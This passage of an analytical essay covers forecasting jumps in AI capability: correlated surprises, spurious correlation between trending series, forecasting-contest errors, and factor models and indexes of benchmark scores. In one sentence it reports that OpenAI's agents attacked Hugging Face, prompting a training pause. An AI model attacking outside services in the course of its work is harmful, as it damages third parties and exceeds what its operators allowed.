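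The standard deviation grows by less than a third, but the chance of a tenfold surprise almost quadruples. A hundredfold surprise becomes more than 100 times as likely, going from about 1 in 820,000 to 1 in 6,700. If a fixed supply of chips gave the two surprises a correlation of −0.5, the standard deviation would be 0.3 and the chance of a tenfold surprise would be about 0.04%.

The dependence can also come from the formula. If C = min(A, T) × T and algorithms are well ahead of compute, capability is T². A surprise of 0.3 orders of magnitude in compute then becomes 0.6 in capability, and the chance of a tenfold surprise is 4.8%. Adding two perfectly correlated surprises gives the same result, though here only compute has a surprise.

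The standard deviations and correlations in this example are assumptions. To judge what correlation is plausible, a forecaster has to consider which shocks might occur. A loss of investor confidence would affect almost every developer, reducing both training runs and experiments. A delay to a new generation of Nvidia chips would also affect almost every developer, because Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of AI compute, according to Epoch AI's estimate. A new training method becomes a shared shock if other companies copy it, as they did with reasoning models.

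Other shocks mainly affect one company. Bogaart and colleagues report that Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped in them from one quarter to the next in 2026. This helps Google and its customers more than companies that rely on Nvidia. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A failed training run, a secret method or data designed for a single benchmark can have even narrower effects.

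An advance at one company can produce a broad jump even if nobody copies it. Frontier metrics record the best result from any developer, so if one company finds a method that improves mathematics, coding and science together, all three frontier scores rise. When one company falls behind, the scores still reflect its rivals' results. Good surprises at a single company are therefore more likely than bad ones to move many frontier metrics at once.

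## Correlated levels and correlated surprises

Metrics that share causes should tend to move together, but correlating their past values is a poor way to check for shared causes. Two metrics that both rise over time will be highly correlated even if they are unrelated. The chance of a joint jump depends on whether their surprises are correlated, which is much harder to find out than whether their past values are.

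### Why rising series look related

Two hypothetical metrics, A and B, each gain either one point or three every year, and a separate coin toss decides the gain for each metric. Each series is a random walk with drift. The drift is the average gain of two points a year, and the surprise is the one point above or below it. The table shows one possible eight-year run, chosen so that the two metrics' yearly gains have a correlation of exactly zero.

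| Year | Gain in A | Level of A | Gain in B | Level of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 11 | 3 | 11 |
| 6 | 1 | 12 | 3 | 14 |
| 7 | 1 | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| 8 | 3 | 16 | 1 | 16 |

The correlation between the levels is 0.98, and it would hardly change if the surprises were related. If B gained one point whenever A gained three, and three whenever A gained one, the correlation between the yearly gains would be −1, but the correlation between the levels would still be 0.96.

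More generally, let μ be the yearly drift of both metrics, σ the standard deviation of their yearly surprises, ρ the correlation between those surprises and T the number of years. The correlation between the levels is then approximately

(μ²T + 2ρσ²) / (μ²T + 2σ²).

With drift μ = 2, surprises of standard deviation σ = 1 and 20 years of data, the correlation between the two metrics' levels is about 0.95 when the surprises are perfectly opposed, 0.98 when they are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. Longer series make the three cases harder to tell apart, because the drift term grows with T and the surprise terms don't.

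Unrelated series can appear related even without drift. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* (1974), Granger and Newbold simulated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks without drift, each 50 steps long, and applied the standard test for a relationship. The test should have found one by mistake in about 5% of pairs, but it did so in roughly three quarters. The statistical software publisher Estima credits them with the term "spurious regression" but notes that Yule had observed the effect in 1926, in random walks he generated by flipping coins.

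### What the remedies remove

The usual remedy is to correlate the changes from one period to the next, called first differences, instead of the levels. When Granger and Newbold did this with their random walks, the rate of false findings fell to between 2% and 10%. They also cite a study of British consumption from 1947 to 1962, in which the money stock and one category of spending explained 99% of the variation in the level of consumption but none of the variation in its yearly changes.

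Differencing can hide real links between metrics. A yearly change contains the errors of two measurements, and if those errors vary as much as the true changes do, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as 0.3. Differencing also misses links that take time, such as extra compute in one year that leads to better algorithms in the next. Granger and Newbold did not think differencing was right for every case and suggested building models with both levels and changes. They were also considering a more ambitious method, which is to fit a forecasting model to each series separately and then relate the residuals. The residuals are the parts that each series' own past can't explain, so they are the kind of surprise that matters for jumps.

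Another option is to fit a trend line to each series, subtract it and correlate what remains. This works well in the coin-toss example, giving a correlation of −0.02. But each surprise in a random walk permanently shifts the level, so what remains moves around the trend line in long swings, and the swings in two series can easily line up by chance. *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis* (Phillips and Durlauf, 1988) studies the effects of such "spurious detrending", where the researcher's model includes a fixed time trend that the process behind the data lacks.

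A researcher can also compare a model's benchmark scores with those of models released around the same time or trained with similar compute. This answers the slightly different question of whether models that beat their contemporaries at mathematics also beat them at coding. If every model released in one quarter were unexpectedly good at everything, comparing models within that quarter would remove the joint surprise completely. Controlling for compute similarly removes any broad jump that came from an unexpectedly large training run.

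### Epoch AI's correlation matrix

Epoch AI has published correlations between score levels on the benchmarks in its Benchmarking Hub. Most models have been evaluated on only some of the benchmarks, so Epoch AI kept a subset in which every pair has at least five models in common. It used rank correlations because scores flatten out near the maximum, which makes the relationship between two benchmarks curved.

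The median correlation across all pairs of benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, but these two figures depend on how Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The benchmarks' correlations with the ECI range from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. High correlations are expected because Epoch AI calculates the ECI from these same benchmarks. The page gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another, and once swaps the two category medians. The summary in Epoch AI's newsletter gives 15 benchmarks and the higher median for pairs in the same category.

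Five shared models is a low minimum, because the rankings of five models on two unrelated tests would have a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Epoch AI also cautions that the choice of models to test may bias the estimates.

The larger problem is the effect of model age, which is strongest for benchmarks that cover many years of releases. METR's time horizon results run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Epoch AI contrasts this with Fiction.liveBench, which covers only models released since December 2024 and so leaves more room for its results to disagree with those of other benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, wide date ranges help explain why the time horizon correlates so highly with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though current models differ on the two.

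How much of the 0.68 would remain after controlling for release date depends on how closely each benchmark follows that date. If r is the correlation between two benchmarks, and a and b are their correlations with release date, the correlation that remains is

(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If both benchmarks had a correlation of 0.6 with release date, controlling for release date would reduce the 0.68 correlation between them to 0.50. If both had a correlation of 0.8 with release date, it would fall to 0.11. The matrix is therefore good evidence that newer models are better at nearly everything, but weak evidence about whether an unexpected gain in one domain comes with unexpected gains in others. Factor models fitted to the same scores have the same weakness.

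### Why joint jumps depend on surprises

A trend already includes each metric's expected rise, so the correlation that comes from metrics rising together adds nothing to the chance of a joint jump. Suppose two benchmarks each have a 5% chance of a jump in a given year, and their surprises follow bell curves. If the surprises have a correlation of 0.11, both benchmarks jump in about 0.4% of years. This rises to 1.2% at a correlation of 0.50 and 1.9% at 0.68. A forecaster who used the correlation between levels instead of the correlation between surprises could therefore overstate the chance of a joint jump almost fivefold.

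The correlation between scores across models can also understate the correlation between surprises. If one company's models are best at software and another's at mathematics, software and mathematics scores may be only weakly correlated across models. But both companies could get better chips in the same quarter and push both frontier scores above trend.

Correlations between surprises are harder to estimate because there are few surprises. Thirty models released over six years provide thirty pairs of scores but only six yearly surprises. Even with ten yearly surprises and an observed correlation of 0.3, the 95% interval runs from −0.41 to 0.78, and models master most benchmarks within ten years. Quarterly data would provide more observations, but noisier ones that are more sensitive to delays in testing.

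### Forecast errors as surprises

Forecasting contests offer a more direct measure, because each forecast error is a surprise and nobody has to choose a trend afterwards.

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters predicted what the best scores on four benchmarks would be at the end of June in each of the next four years. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exams in many subjects. Something Something v2 tests whether a model can recognize actions in video, and adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether it can classify images altered to fool it. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first forecasts with the results.

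A later survey by the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict benchmark scores for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the outcomes. Three of the benchmarks cover practical computer work: Cybench (cybersecurity competitions), OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer desktop) and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software).

| Year | Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Error in points | Error in log-odds |
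|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.94 |
| 2022 | MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.44 |
| 2022 | Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | +0.12 |
| 2022 | Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | −0.18 |
| 2025 | Cybench | 62% | 82% | +20.0 | +1.03 |
| 2025 | OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 | +0.57 |
| 2025 | FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 | +0.03 |
| 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 | −0.55 |

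In 2022, scores on the two language tests, MATH and MMLU, were so far above the forecasts that they landed in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. Robustness to altered images fell short of its forecast, but video recognition came in slightly above, so the results don't divide neatly into language and vision. The forecasters had given at least some weight to outcomes like these last two.

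The MATH surprise depended on a single day. The 50.3% result came from Minerva, a language model trained further on mathematical text, which its developers released on the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier, the best score was still about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. When scores rise this suddenly, whether a forecast is too high or too low can depend on the exact end date.

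In 2025, forecasts missed in opposite directions even among tests that involve a lot of coding. The result on Cybench was far above its forecast, while the result on SWE-bench Verified was below. The SWE-bench forecast of 88% may have left no room for a positive surprise, because all the models together had solved only 87% of the problems in Epoch AI's own runs, which put the forecast close to the practical maximum. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems also included in the survey, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13, on a scale that puts human experts at 1.

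Seven of the nine benchmark errors are positive, but two of those are close to zero. A fair coin gives at least seven heads in nine tosses 9% of the time, so this is weak evidence at best.

### Larger contests

The Forecasting Research Institute found a more consistent pattern in its 2022 tournament of 169 experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results that AI achieved on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. They gave 2.3% to a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which AI systems achieved in July of that year. Domain experts gave the four outcomes 21.4%, 25%, 43.5% and 8.6%.

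If the four outcomes were independent and the superforecasters' probabilities were correct, all four would happen about once in 32,000 tries. With the experts' probabilities, it would be once in 500. Either the outcomes depended heavily on one another, or the individual probabilities were too low. Both are probably true. All four tests measure language or mathematics, so a better language model scores higher on all of them.

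The institute's more recent panels have also made forecasts that were too low. In late 2025, the median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the median forecast for the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had each solved just one, but between them they had solved three, so the jump partly reflects one model solving problems that several could already solve separately.

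In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon, the length of the longest tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability, by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

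Metrics other than benchmarks show a different pattern. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in compute and in the number of research papers. Across all the questions, there was no evidence of bias in either direction. Prieto doubts that some of these measures are very informative about AI, since one of them tracked general supercomputers, many of which do no AI training. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a surprise in benchmark scores will be accompanied by a surprise in the same direction in compute.

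Two older models of AI timelines, by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, provide similar evidence. According to a review by the writer Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, both were close on spending and the price of compute. But they assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of a single image-recognition task. Much of the error therefore came from a poor estimate of how fast algorithms were already improving, and it could have arisen without any acceleration.

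### Common shock or common bias

Errors with the same sign can come from a shock that moves many metrics, such as a new training method, or from forecasters who are too cautious about everything. These explanations are impossible to tell apart in a single contest, because each adds something to every error. Over several contests, a constant bias gives errors the same sign every year but creates no correlation between them, because calculating a correlation subtracts each metric's average error first. Common shocks do create a correlation, because they make the errors unusually large together in some years and unusually small together in others.

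The same results can surprise one forecaster and not another. By mid-2023 the best MATH score had risen to 69.6%. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that this was within the Hypermind forecasters' range, but that the MMLU result was again far above anything they considered likely. In Steinhardt's own forecasts, the results fell at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so he was slightly too optimistic about MATH and slightly too pessimistic about MMLU. GPT-4 had set the MMLU record, and a version of GPT-4 with further training had set the MATH record. A single model therefore moved both benchmarks, but neither result much surprised Steinhardt, who expected larger and better models.

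Hypermind's errors came partly from its software, which in some cases limited how wide a forecast could be. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, said of the 2022 results that a wider range might have covered the MMLU score, but that the MATH score would very likely still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid another group, Samotsvety, for a forecast without this limit, and the 2022 MATH score was already at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

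Forecasters who expected very fast progress have erred in the opposite direction. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Quantitative metrics in 2025 advanced at roughly 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, even though they rose faster than cautious forecasters expected. When a forecaster's errors on several metrics all have the same sign, this is partly because of how fast that forecaster expected AI to progress overall.

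However, general pessimism about technology doesn't explain the cautious forecasts, because the same participants in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Superforecasters expected such machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. If there was a bias, it was specific to AI or to benchmarks.

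Individual forecasters also don't always err in the same direction. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. A later post from the same AI safety group, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, describes Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 as significantly above expectations, and says Opus 4.6 then exceeded expectations that had already risen. This looks more like a real change in the pace of progress than a fixed bias, though two surprises in a row can also mean that a forecaster adjusted too little after the first.

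The contests give moderate evidence that surprises on language, mathematics and coding benchmarks tend to go in the same direction, and much less evidence that this extends to robustness, compute or economic measures. There are too few contests to estimate the correlation usefully.

Bias can make forecasters underestimate the chance of a broad jump even if the surprises are independent. If cautious forecasters give each of ten metrics a 5% chance of a jump when the true chance is 10%, the true chance of at least five jumps is 0.16%, about 26 times the 0.0064% implied by their forecasts.

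If a forecaster doesn't know the size of a bias shared by all ten forecasts, the jumps are dependent from the forecaster's point of view, as they would be with a common factor. Suppose the true chance of a jump is either 2% for all ten metrics or 8% for all ten, with equal probability. The average is still 5%, and the metrics are independent once the true figure is known, but the chance of at least five jumps is 0.029%, more than four times as high as if the chance were known to be 5%. The first few jumps would be evidence for the higher figure, which would raise the forecaster's estimate of the chance of further jumps.

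## Factor models of benchmark scores

Forecasting contests have produced only a few surprises, but benchmark tables cover thousands of models. A factor model summarises such a table with a few common factors, which are unobserved quantities that each affect many scores. Several studies have found that one factor explains most of the differences between models, but this does not establish that a jump on one test would bring jumps on the others. The size of that factor depends on the method, the models and the tests, and a large factor can appear even when none of the scores were surprising.

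### Three methods on one small table

Suppose five models take three tests and get these scores:

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Reading | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| D | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| E | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. The analyst first rescales each test to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the total variance equals the number of tests, here 3. Every pair of tests in this table has a correlation of 0.7, so the best weights are equal and the first component ranks the models by their average rescaled score. Its variance is 1 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 2.4, or 80% of the total. The other two components account for 10% each and reflect the different strengths of A, B and C.

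Factor analysis separates the variation a test shares with other tests from the variation specific to that test. With one factor, each rescaled score equals the test's loading times the factor, plus a residual. If the residuals of different tests are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. When every pair has a correlation of 0.7, each test has a loading of √0.7, or about 0.84, so the factor explains 70% of each test's variance and the residual accounts for the other 30%. PCA gave 80% for the same table because it has no separate residual for each test, so its first component includes some test-specific variation.

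The residuals show where a model does better or worse than its overall level suggests. For Model A, the usual estimate of the factor predicts about 41% on every test. A scored 50% on reading and 30% on coding, so its residuals are about +9 and −11 points. These might reflect a real strength and a real weakness, or just noise. A second reading test would help tell which.

Researchers in educational testing developed item response theory (IRT) to compare students who had sat different exams. The ECI's formula, given earlier in log-odds, is a simple version of it:

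expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model should score 50% on a benchmark when its capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D. The benchmark's slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so the same rise takes about 35 points. If capability rises 14 points a year, this takes 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. A rapid rise on a steep benchmark can therefore come from an ordinary gain in capability.

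IRT can also put tests from different years on the same scale. Suppose all three tests in the small table have a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Model E scored 70%, so its capability is the log-odds of 70%, or 0.85. Suppose E then scores only 20% on a new, harder test with the same slope. The log-odds of 20% are −1.39, so the new test has a difficulty of 0.85 + 1.39, or about 2.23. If a later model, F, takes only the new test and scores 50%, its capability is also 2.23, and it should score about 90% on each of the old tests.

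Model E is the only link between the two periods in this example, so any error in its result shifts every later capability estimate. If E had scored 30% on the new test, F's estimated capability would have been 1.69. The analyst also has to assume the new test's slope, because estimating both slope and difficulty takes at least two overlapping models.

The ECI has many such links, and Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI added older benchmarks, with scores from developers' own reports, because a wider range of difficulty makes the estimates more precise. The links are weaker for small models, which Epoch AI tests less often than frontier models, according to the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. When the index came out, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time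 horizon.

### How many factors researchers have found

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reviews three early attempts to find the abilities behind benchmark scores. Burnell and colleagues (2023) used exploratory factor analysis, which infers from the data which tests load on which factor. With 29 models and 34 tasks, they found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension was the largest, accounting for 33% of the variance that the tests shared. It correlated at 0.43 and 0.51 with the other two, so the factors were far from independent. The factor model fitted the data worse than social scientists usually accept, which the researchers attributed to their small sample.

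Ilić and Gignac (2024) began with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and cut them to 591 by removing near-duplicates and other redundant entries. They specified their factors in advance from a theory of human intelligence, but those factors did not fit the scores. The version that did fit had one general factor and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. The general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and explained 65.6% of the variance. Model size explained about a quarter of the variation in the general factor.

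Ruan and colleagues (2024) focused more on prediction. They applied PCA to 77 models' scores on seven benchmarks. The first component explained about 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained 96.7%. In their "observational scaling laws," each model family converts compute into these components at its own rate, but the relationship between components and scores is the same for all families. The researchers could therefore use weaker models' results to predict how stronger models would do on other tasks, and these predictions were more accurate than those based on compute or model size.

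Later studies disagree more about the number of factors. In 2025, Epoch AI applied PCA to the data behind the ECI and found that the first component explained about half the variance and the second was borderline significant. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance across ten benchmarks. Every loading was above 0.76, so the factor explained more than half the variance in each benchmark. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the first component explained 90% of the variance across five benchmarks. But Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, needed eight factors to describe 44 tasks, including factors for everyday language understanding, long documents, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning.

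| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Largest factor | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 34 | Factor analysis | 33% of shared variance | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | 65.6% of total variance | 2 |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | PCA | About 80% of total variance | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | PCA | About 50% of total variance | 1, perhaps 2 |
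| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Factor analysis | 72% or 41% of shared variance | 5 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Factor analysis | – | 8 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% of total variance | 1 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | PCA | 90% of total variance | 1 |

The percentages in the table don't all measure the same thing. In the example with five models, the first component explains 80% of the total variance and the single factor explains 70%. That factor also explains 100% of the shared variance, because it is the only factor. Burnell's 33% is therefore not directly comparable with the 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues found.

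### Why the answers differ

The result can depend heavily on which models are included. Across all five models in the example, each pair of tests has a correlation of 0.7. Leaving out D and E changes the correlation to −0.5 and removes the general factor, because A, B and C have the same average, so a model that is better at one test has to be worse at another. A sample that runs from very weak to very strong models will usually show a large first factor, while particular strengths explain more of the variation in scores among close competitors.

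Release dates have a similar effect, as they did in Epoch AI's correlation matrix. When Krakauer analysed four successive periods separately, the first component's share of variance on four benchmarks was 79%, 92%, 80% and then 64% after reasoning models arrived. The periods contain only three, eight, seven and four models, which limits what the fall to 64% can show. Three models can produce at most two components, so the first must account for at least half the variance whatever the scores are.

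Test selection matters too. Maimon and colleagues' tasks include sentiment classification, summarisation and questions about social bias, while Haznitrama and colleagues chose ten benchmarks widely used to measure general ability. The two groups also used different rules for how many factors to keep. Maimon and colleagues kept factors that explained more than one test's worth of variance, and aimed to explain 85% of the total. Haznitrama and colleagues used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than those found in random data of the same size.

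The eight factors were fairly stable. They hardly changed when Maimon and colleagues removed 30% of the models at random, and some merged when the researchers allowed only six or seven factors. The researchers don't claim that eight is the only correct number. They also compared factor analysis with PCA on 13 models rated in Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. The average of the eight factor scores correlated at 0.73 with those ratings, compared with only 0.28 for the PCA version. A plain average of the task scores reached about 0.86, so the comparison is stronger evidence against PCA than for eight factors.

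The scale of the scores also influences how many large factors appear. Kearns analysed 19 reasoning and language tasks and found one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the shared variance. After adding model size, converting the scores to a log-odds scale and correcting them for lucky guesses, Kearns found two large factors, which explained 41% and 36%. Kearns argues that the dominant factor was mostly a stand-in for model size. But converting the scores without adding model size gave almost the same result, with the two largest factors at 41% and 37%. The change of scale therefore seems to have split the dominant factor, whether or not model size was included.

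Model size explains part of the correlation between tasks. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns removed what size alone could predict. Much of the correlation is therefore left to other causes, such as training data and methods.

Most benchmark tables also have many missing scores. Krakauer's has scores for 42% of the possible pairs of models and benchmarks. Epoch AI filled the gaps in the data for its PCA with average scores from the five most similar models. This can hide a model's narrow strength, because the model gets about the same score as similar models on a test it never took. Dropping every model with a gap avoids this problem but leaves a smaller sample that may overrepresent well-known models.

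When there are two or more factors, the analyst can rotate them, which means describing the same scores with different axes. Suppose mathematics has loadings of 0.7 on a general factor and 0.5 on a second factor, while coding has 0.7 and −0.5. The general factor explains 49% of the two tests' variance and the second explains 25%. After a 45-degree rotation, mathematics loads 0.85 on one factor and 0.14 on the other, coding does the reverse, and each factor explains 37%. The correlation between the tests is 0.24 either way, so the data fit one general ability plus a contrast between mathematics and coding exactly as well as they fit two separate skills.

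### The Bayesian ECI

For the original ECI, Epoch AI chose the values of C, D and α that minimized the squared errors in the predicted scores. By November 2026, it had switched to a Bayesian model, which starts with a wide range of possible values and uses the scores to narrow them to the plausible ones. Each AI model's ECI is now the average of its plausible values, with an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the Bayesian model's assumptions are right. Epoch AI uses no information about release dates, developers or compute, so the method does not assume that newer models are better.

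The new method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. The noise is largest for scores around 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. If the standard deviation is 10 points at an expected score of 50%, it is 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%.

A forecaster can use these estimates to calculate the probability that a past jump occurred. The method typically produces 1,000 draws, each with values for every model and benchmark. The forecaster can fit the trend in each draw and check whether the latest model exceeded it by, say, three months. If it did in 850 draws, the probability of a jump is 85%. This works better than checking whether the intervals of two models overlap, because an error in a benchmark's difficulty shifts the estimates for several models together and partly cancels out when the forecaster compares them.

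But the intervals leave out some uncertainty. The two models that anchor the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no intervals, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. The method also assumes that one capability is enough to explain the scores and that the chosen benchmarks are suitable.

Benchmark scores near 100% give especially imprecise estimates of a model's capability. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of the ECI. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath gives a capability estimate of 161.6 ± 0.75 points, while a score of 95% gives 176 ± 4.

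A perfect score is harder still to interpret. Epoch AI models the noise with a beta distribution, which cannot produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so it clips 100% to 99.9% and 0% to 0.1%. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) criticises the index for depending on this choice.

The problem can arise because a perfect score should mean only that a model is well above the benchmark's difficulty, but under the formula, a score clipped to 99.9% fits some capabilities better than others. For a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and a standard deviation of 10 points at an expected score of 50%, if 99.9% is the only result, the best-fitting capability is about 21 points above the benchmark's difficulty. Clipping at 99% would make it 17 points, and clipping at 99.99% would make it 23. The old method was much less sensitive to the clipping point because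 the squared difference between 99% and 99.9% is tiny.

The effect on a real model should be smaller, since Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. It probably matters most for the best models, which have the most scores near the top. Four ECI points are more than three months of progress at the recent rate, so a forecaster using a three-month threshold should check whether a jump still appears under a different clipping rule.

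### An index with four skills

An independent extension of the ECI gives each model four abilities instead of one: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge, agentic skill and older question-answering skill. Each benchmark has a difficulty and four loadings, which set how much each ability counts towards the score. The formula adds the weighted abilities, so a model can make up for weakness in one with strength in another. It also includes a minimum score for guessing, such as 25% on a test with four options per question.

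There are four skills partly because the developers included people as well as AI models. Most people do very well on abstract visual puzzles and near chance on graduate science questions, while many AI models do the opposite, so no single ranking can fit both patterns. A table of AI models alone contains less of this contrast, which is another way the choice of test-takers affects the number of factors.

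The scores cover only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and repeated runs on the scores alone found different sets of skills. The developers had to assume that human experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill and that a new release in a model family tends to improve on the last one. With both assumptions, all ten runs agreed on the four skills, although four runs placed the human groups and some older models differently. Fitting three skills instead of four still gave inconsistent results.

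The extended version predicted held-out scores much better than a single ability did. This is good evidence that one number does not fully describe ability, at least when the data include people, but weaker evidence about whether the four skills rise together. When a new model has few results, its estimated skills depend partly on the assumption that it improved on its predecessor. No current frontier model has results on the tests that best define the older question-answering skill, so recent estimates of that skill come from this assumption instead of from scores.

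### From differences between models to jumps

Factor models are useful for putting models from different years on one scale and for predicting scores on tests that nobody has run. Kearns tested the predictions by leaving out one task at a time, estimating abilities from the other 18, and using the lowest 80% of scores on the missing task to predict the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 3.56 for predictions from model size alone. PCA's error was 1.47, which was not significantly worse than factor analysis. Maimon and colleagues estimated a new model's results on all 44 tasks from 12 of them, with an average squared error of about a tenth of the scores' variance.

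PCA and factor analysis don't measure how surprises move together. In the example with five models, suppose A, B and C came out in one year, D in the next and E in the year after. A forecaster who correctly expected the average score to go from 40% to 60% and then 70% might see no surprise on any test. The first component would still account for 80% of the variance, as it would if D's gains had surprised everyone. Distinguishing these cases requires the release dates and a forecast, which neither method uses.

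The ECI's formula also assumes that an increase in capability is broad, raising the expected score on every benchmark. If a model's capability rises by 14 points from the level where it scores 50% on a benchmark, its expected score rises to 95% if the benchmark is ARC-AGI and 75% if it is WeirdML. A jump in one domain can appear only as a large residual, or as a smaller rise in capability that wrongly raises expected scores in all the other domains. A forecaster who wants to know how broad a jump was should therefore use actual scores rather than the ones the index predicts.

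A skill that no benchmark tests has no loading. The general ECI, for example, includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a separate cyber index. A jump confined to cybersecurity would therefore leave the general index almost unchanged.

The same applies to more basic abilities. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for AI models, and the combined results correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. For visual puzzles alone, the correlation was only 0.09. On a difficult image version of a memory game, several models scored close to zero even with a full record of their earlier moves, while people averaged 88% without one. The study compared just ten models, so the correlations are rough. Even so, we can't tell from a single factor that explains 75% of the variance on ten popular benchmarks whether skills like these would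 improve in the same jump.

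## Why one factor dominates: shared ability or shared effort

One factor can explain most of the variation in benchmark scores even if models have no single underlying ability. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce such a factor, one "deep" and one "contingent". In the deep world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it makes the model better at everything. In the contingent world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to do unrelated work to improve each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all the abilities.

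The history of AI has examples of each. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Later, language models trained only to predict the next word of web text overtook specialised programs on one language task after another.

### Why the scores look the same

Suppose a developer releases three models and tests each on mathematics and coding. In the deep world, the models' general ability is 1, 2 and 3, and each model's score in both subjects equals its general ability. In the contingent world, the developer spends $10 million, $20 million and $30 million per subject on the three models, and every $10 million adds one point to the score in that subject. The two tables of scores are identical, so they have the same correlations and factors. The common factor is general ability in the deep world and total effort in the contingent one.

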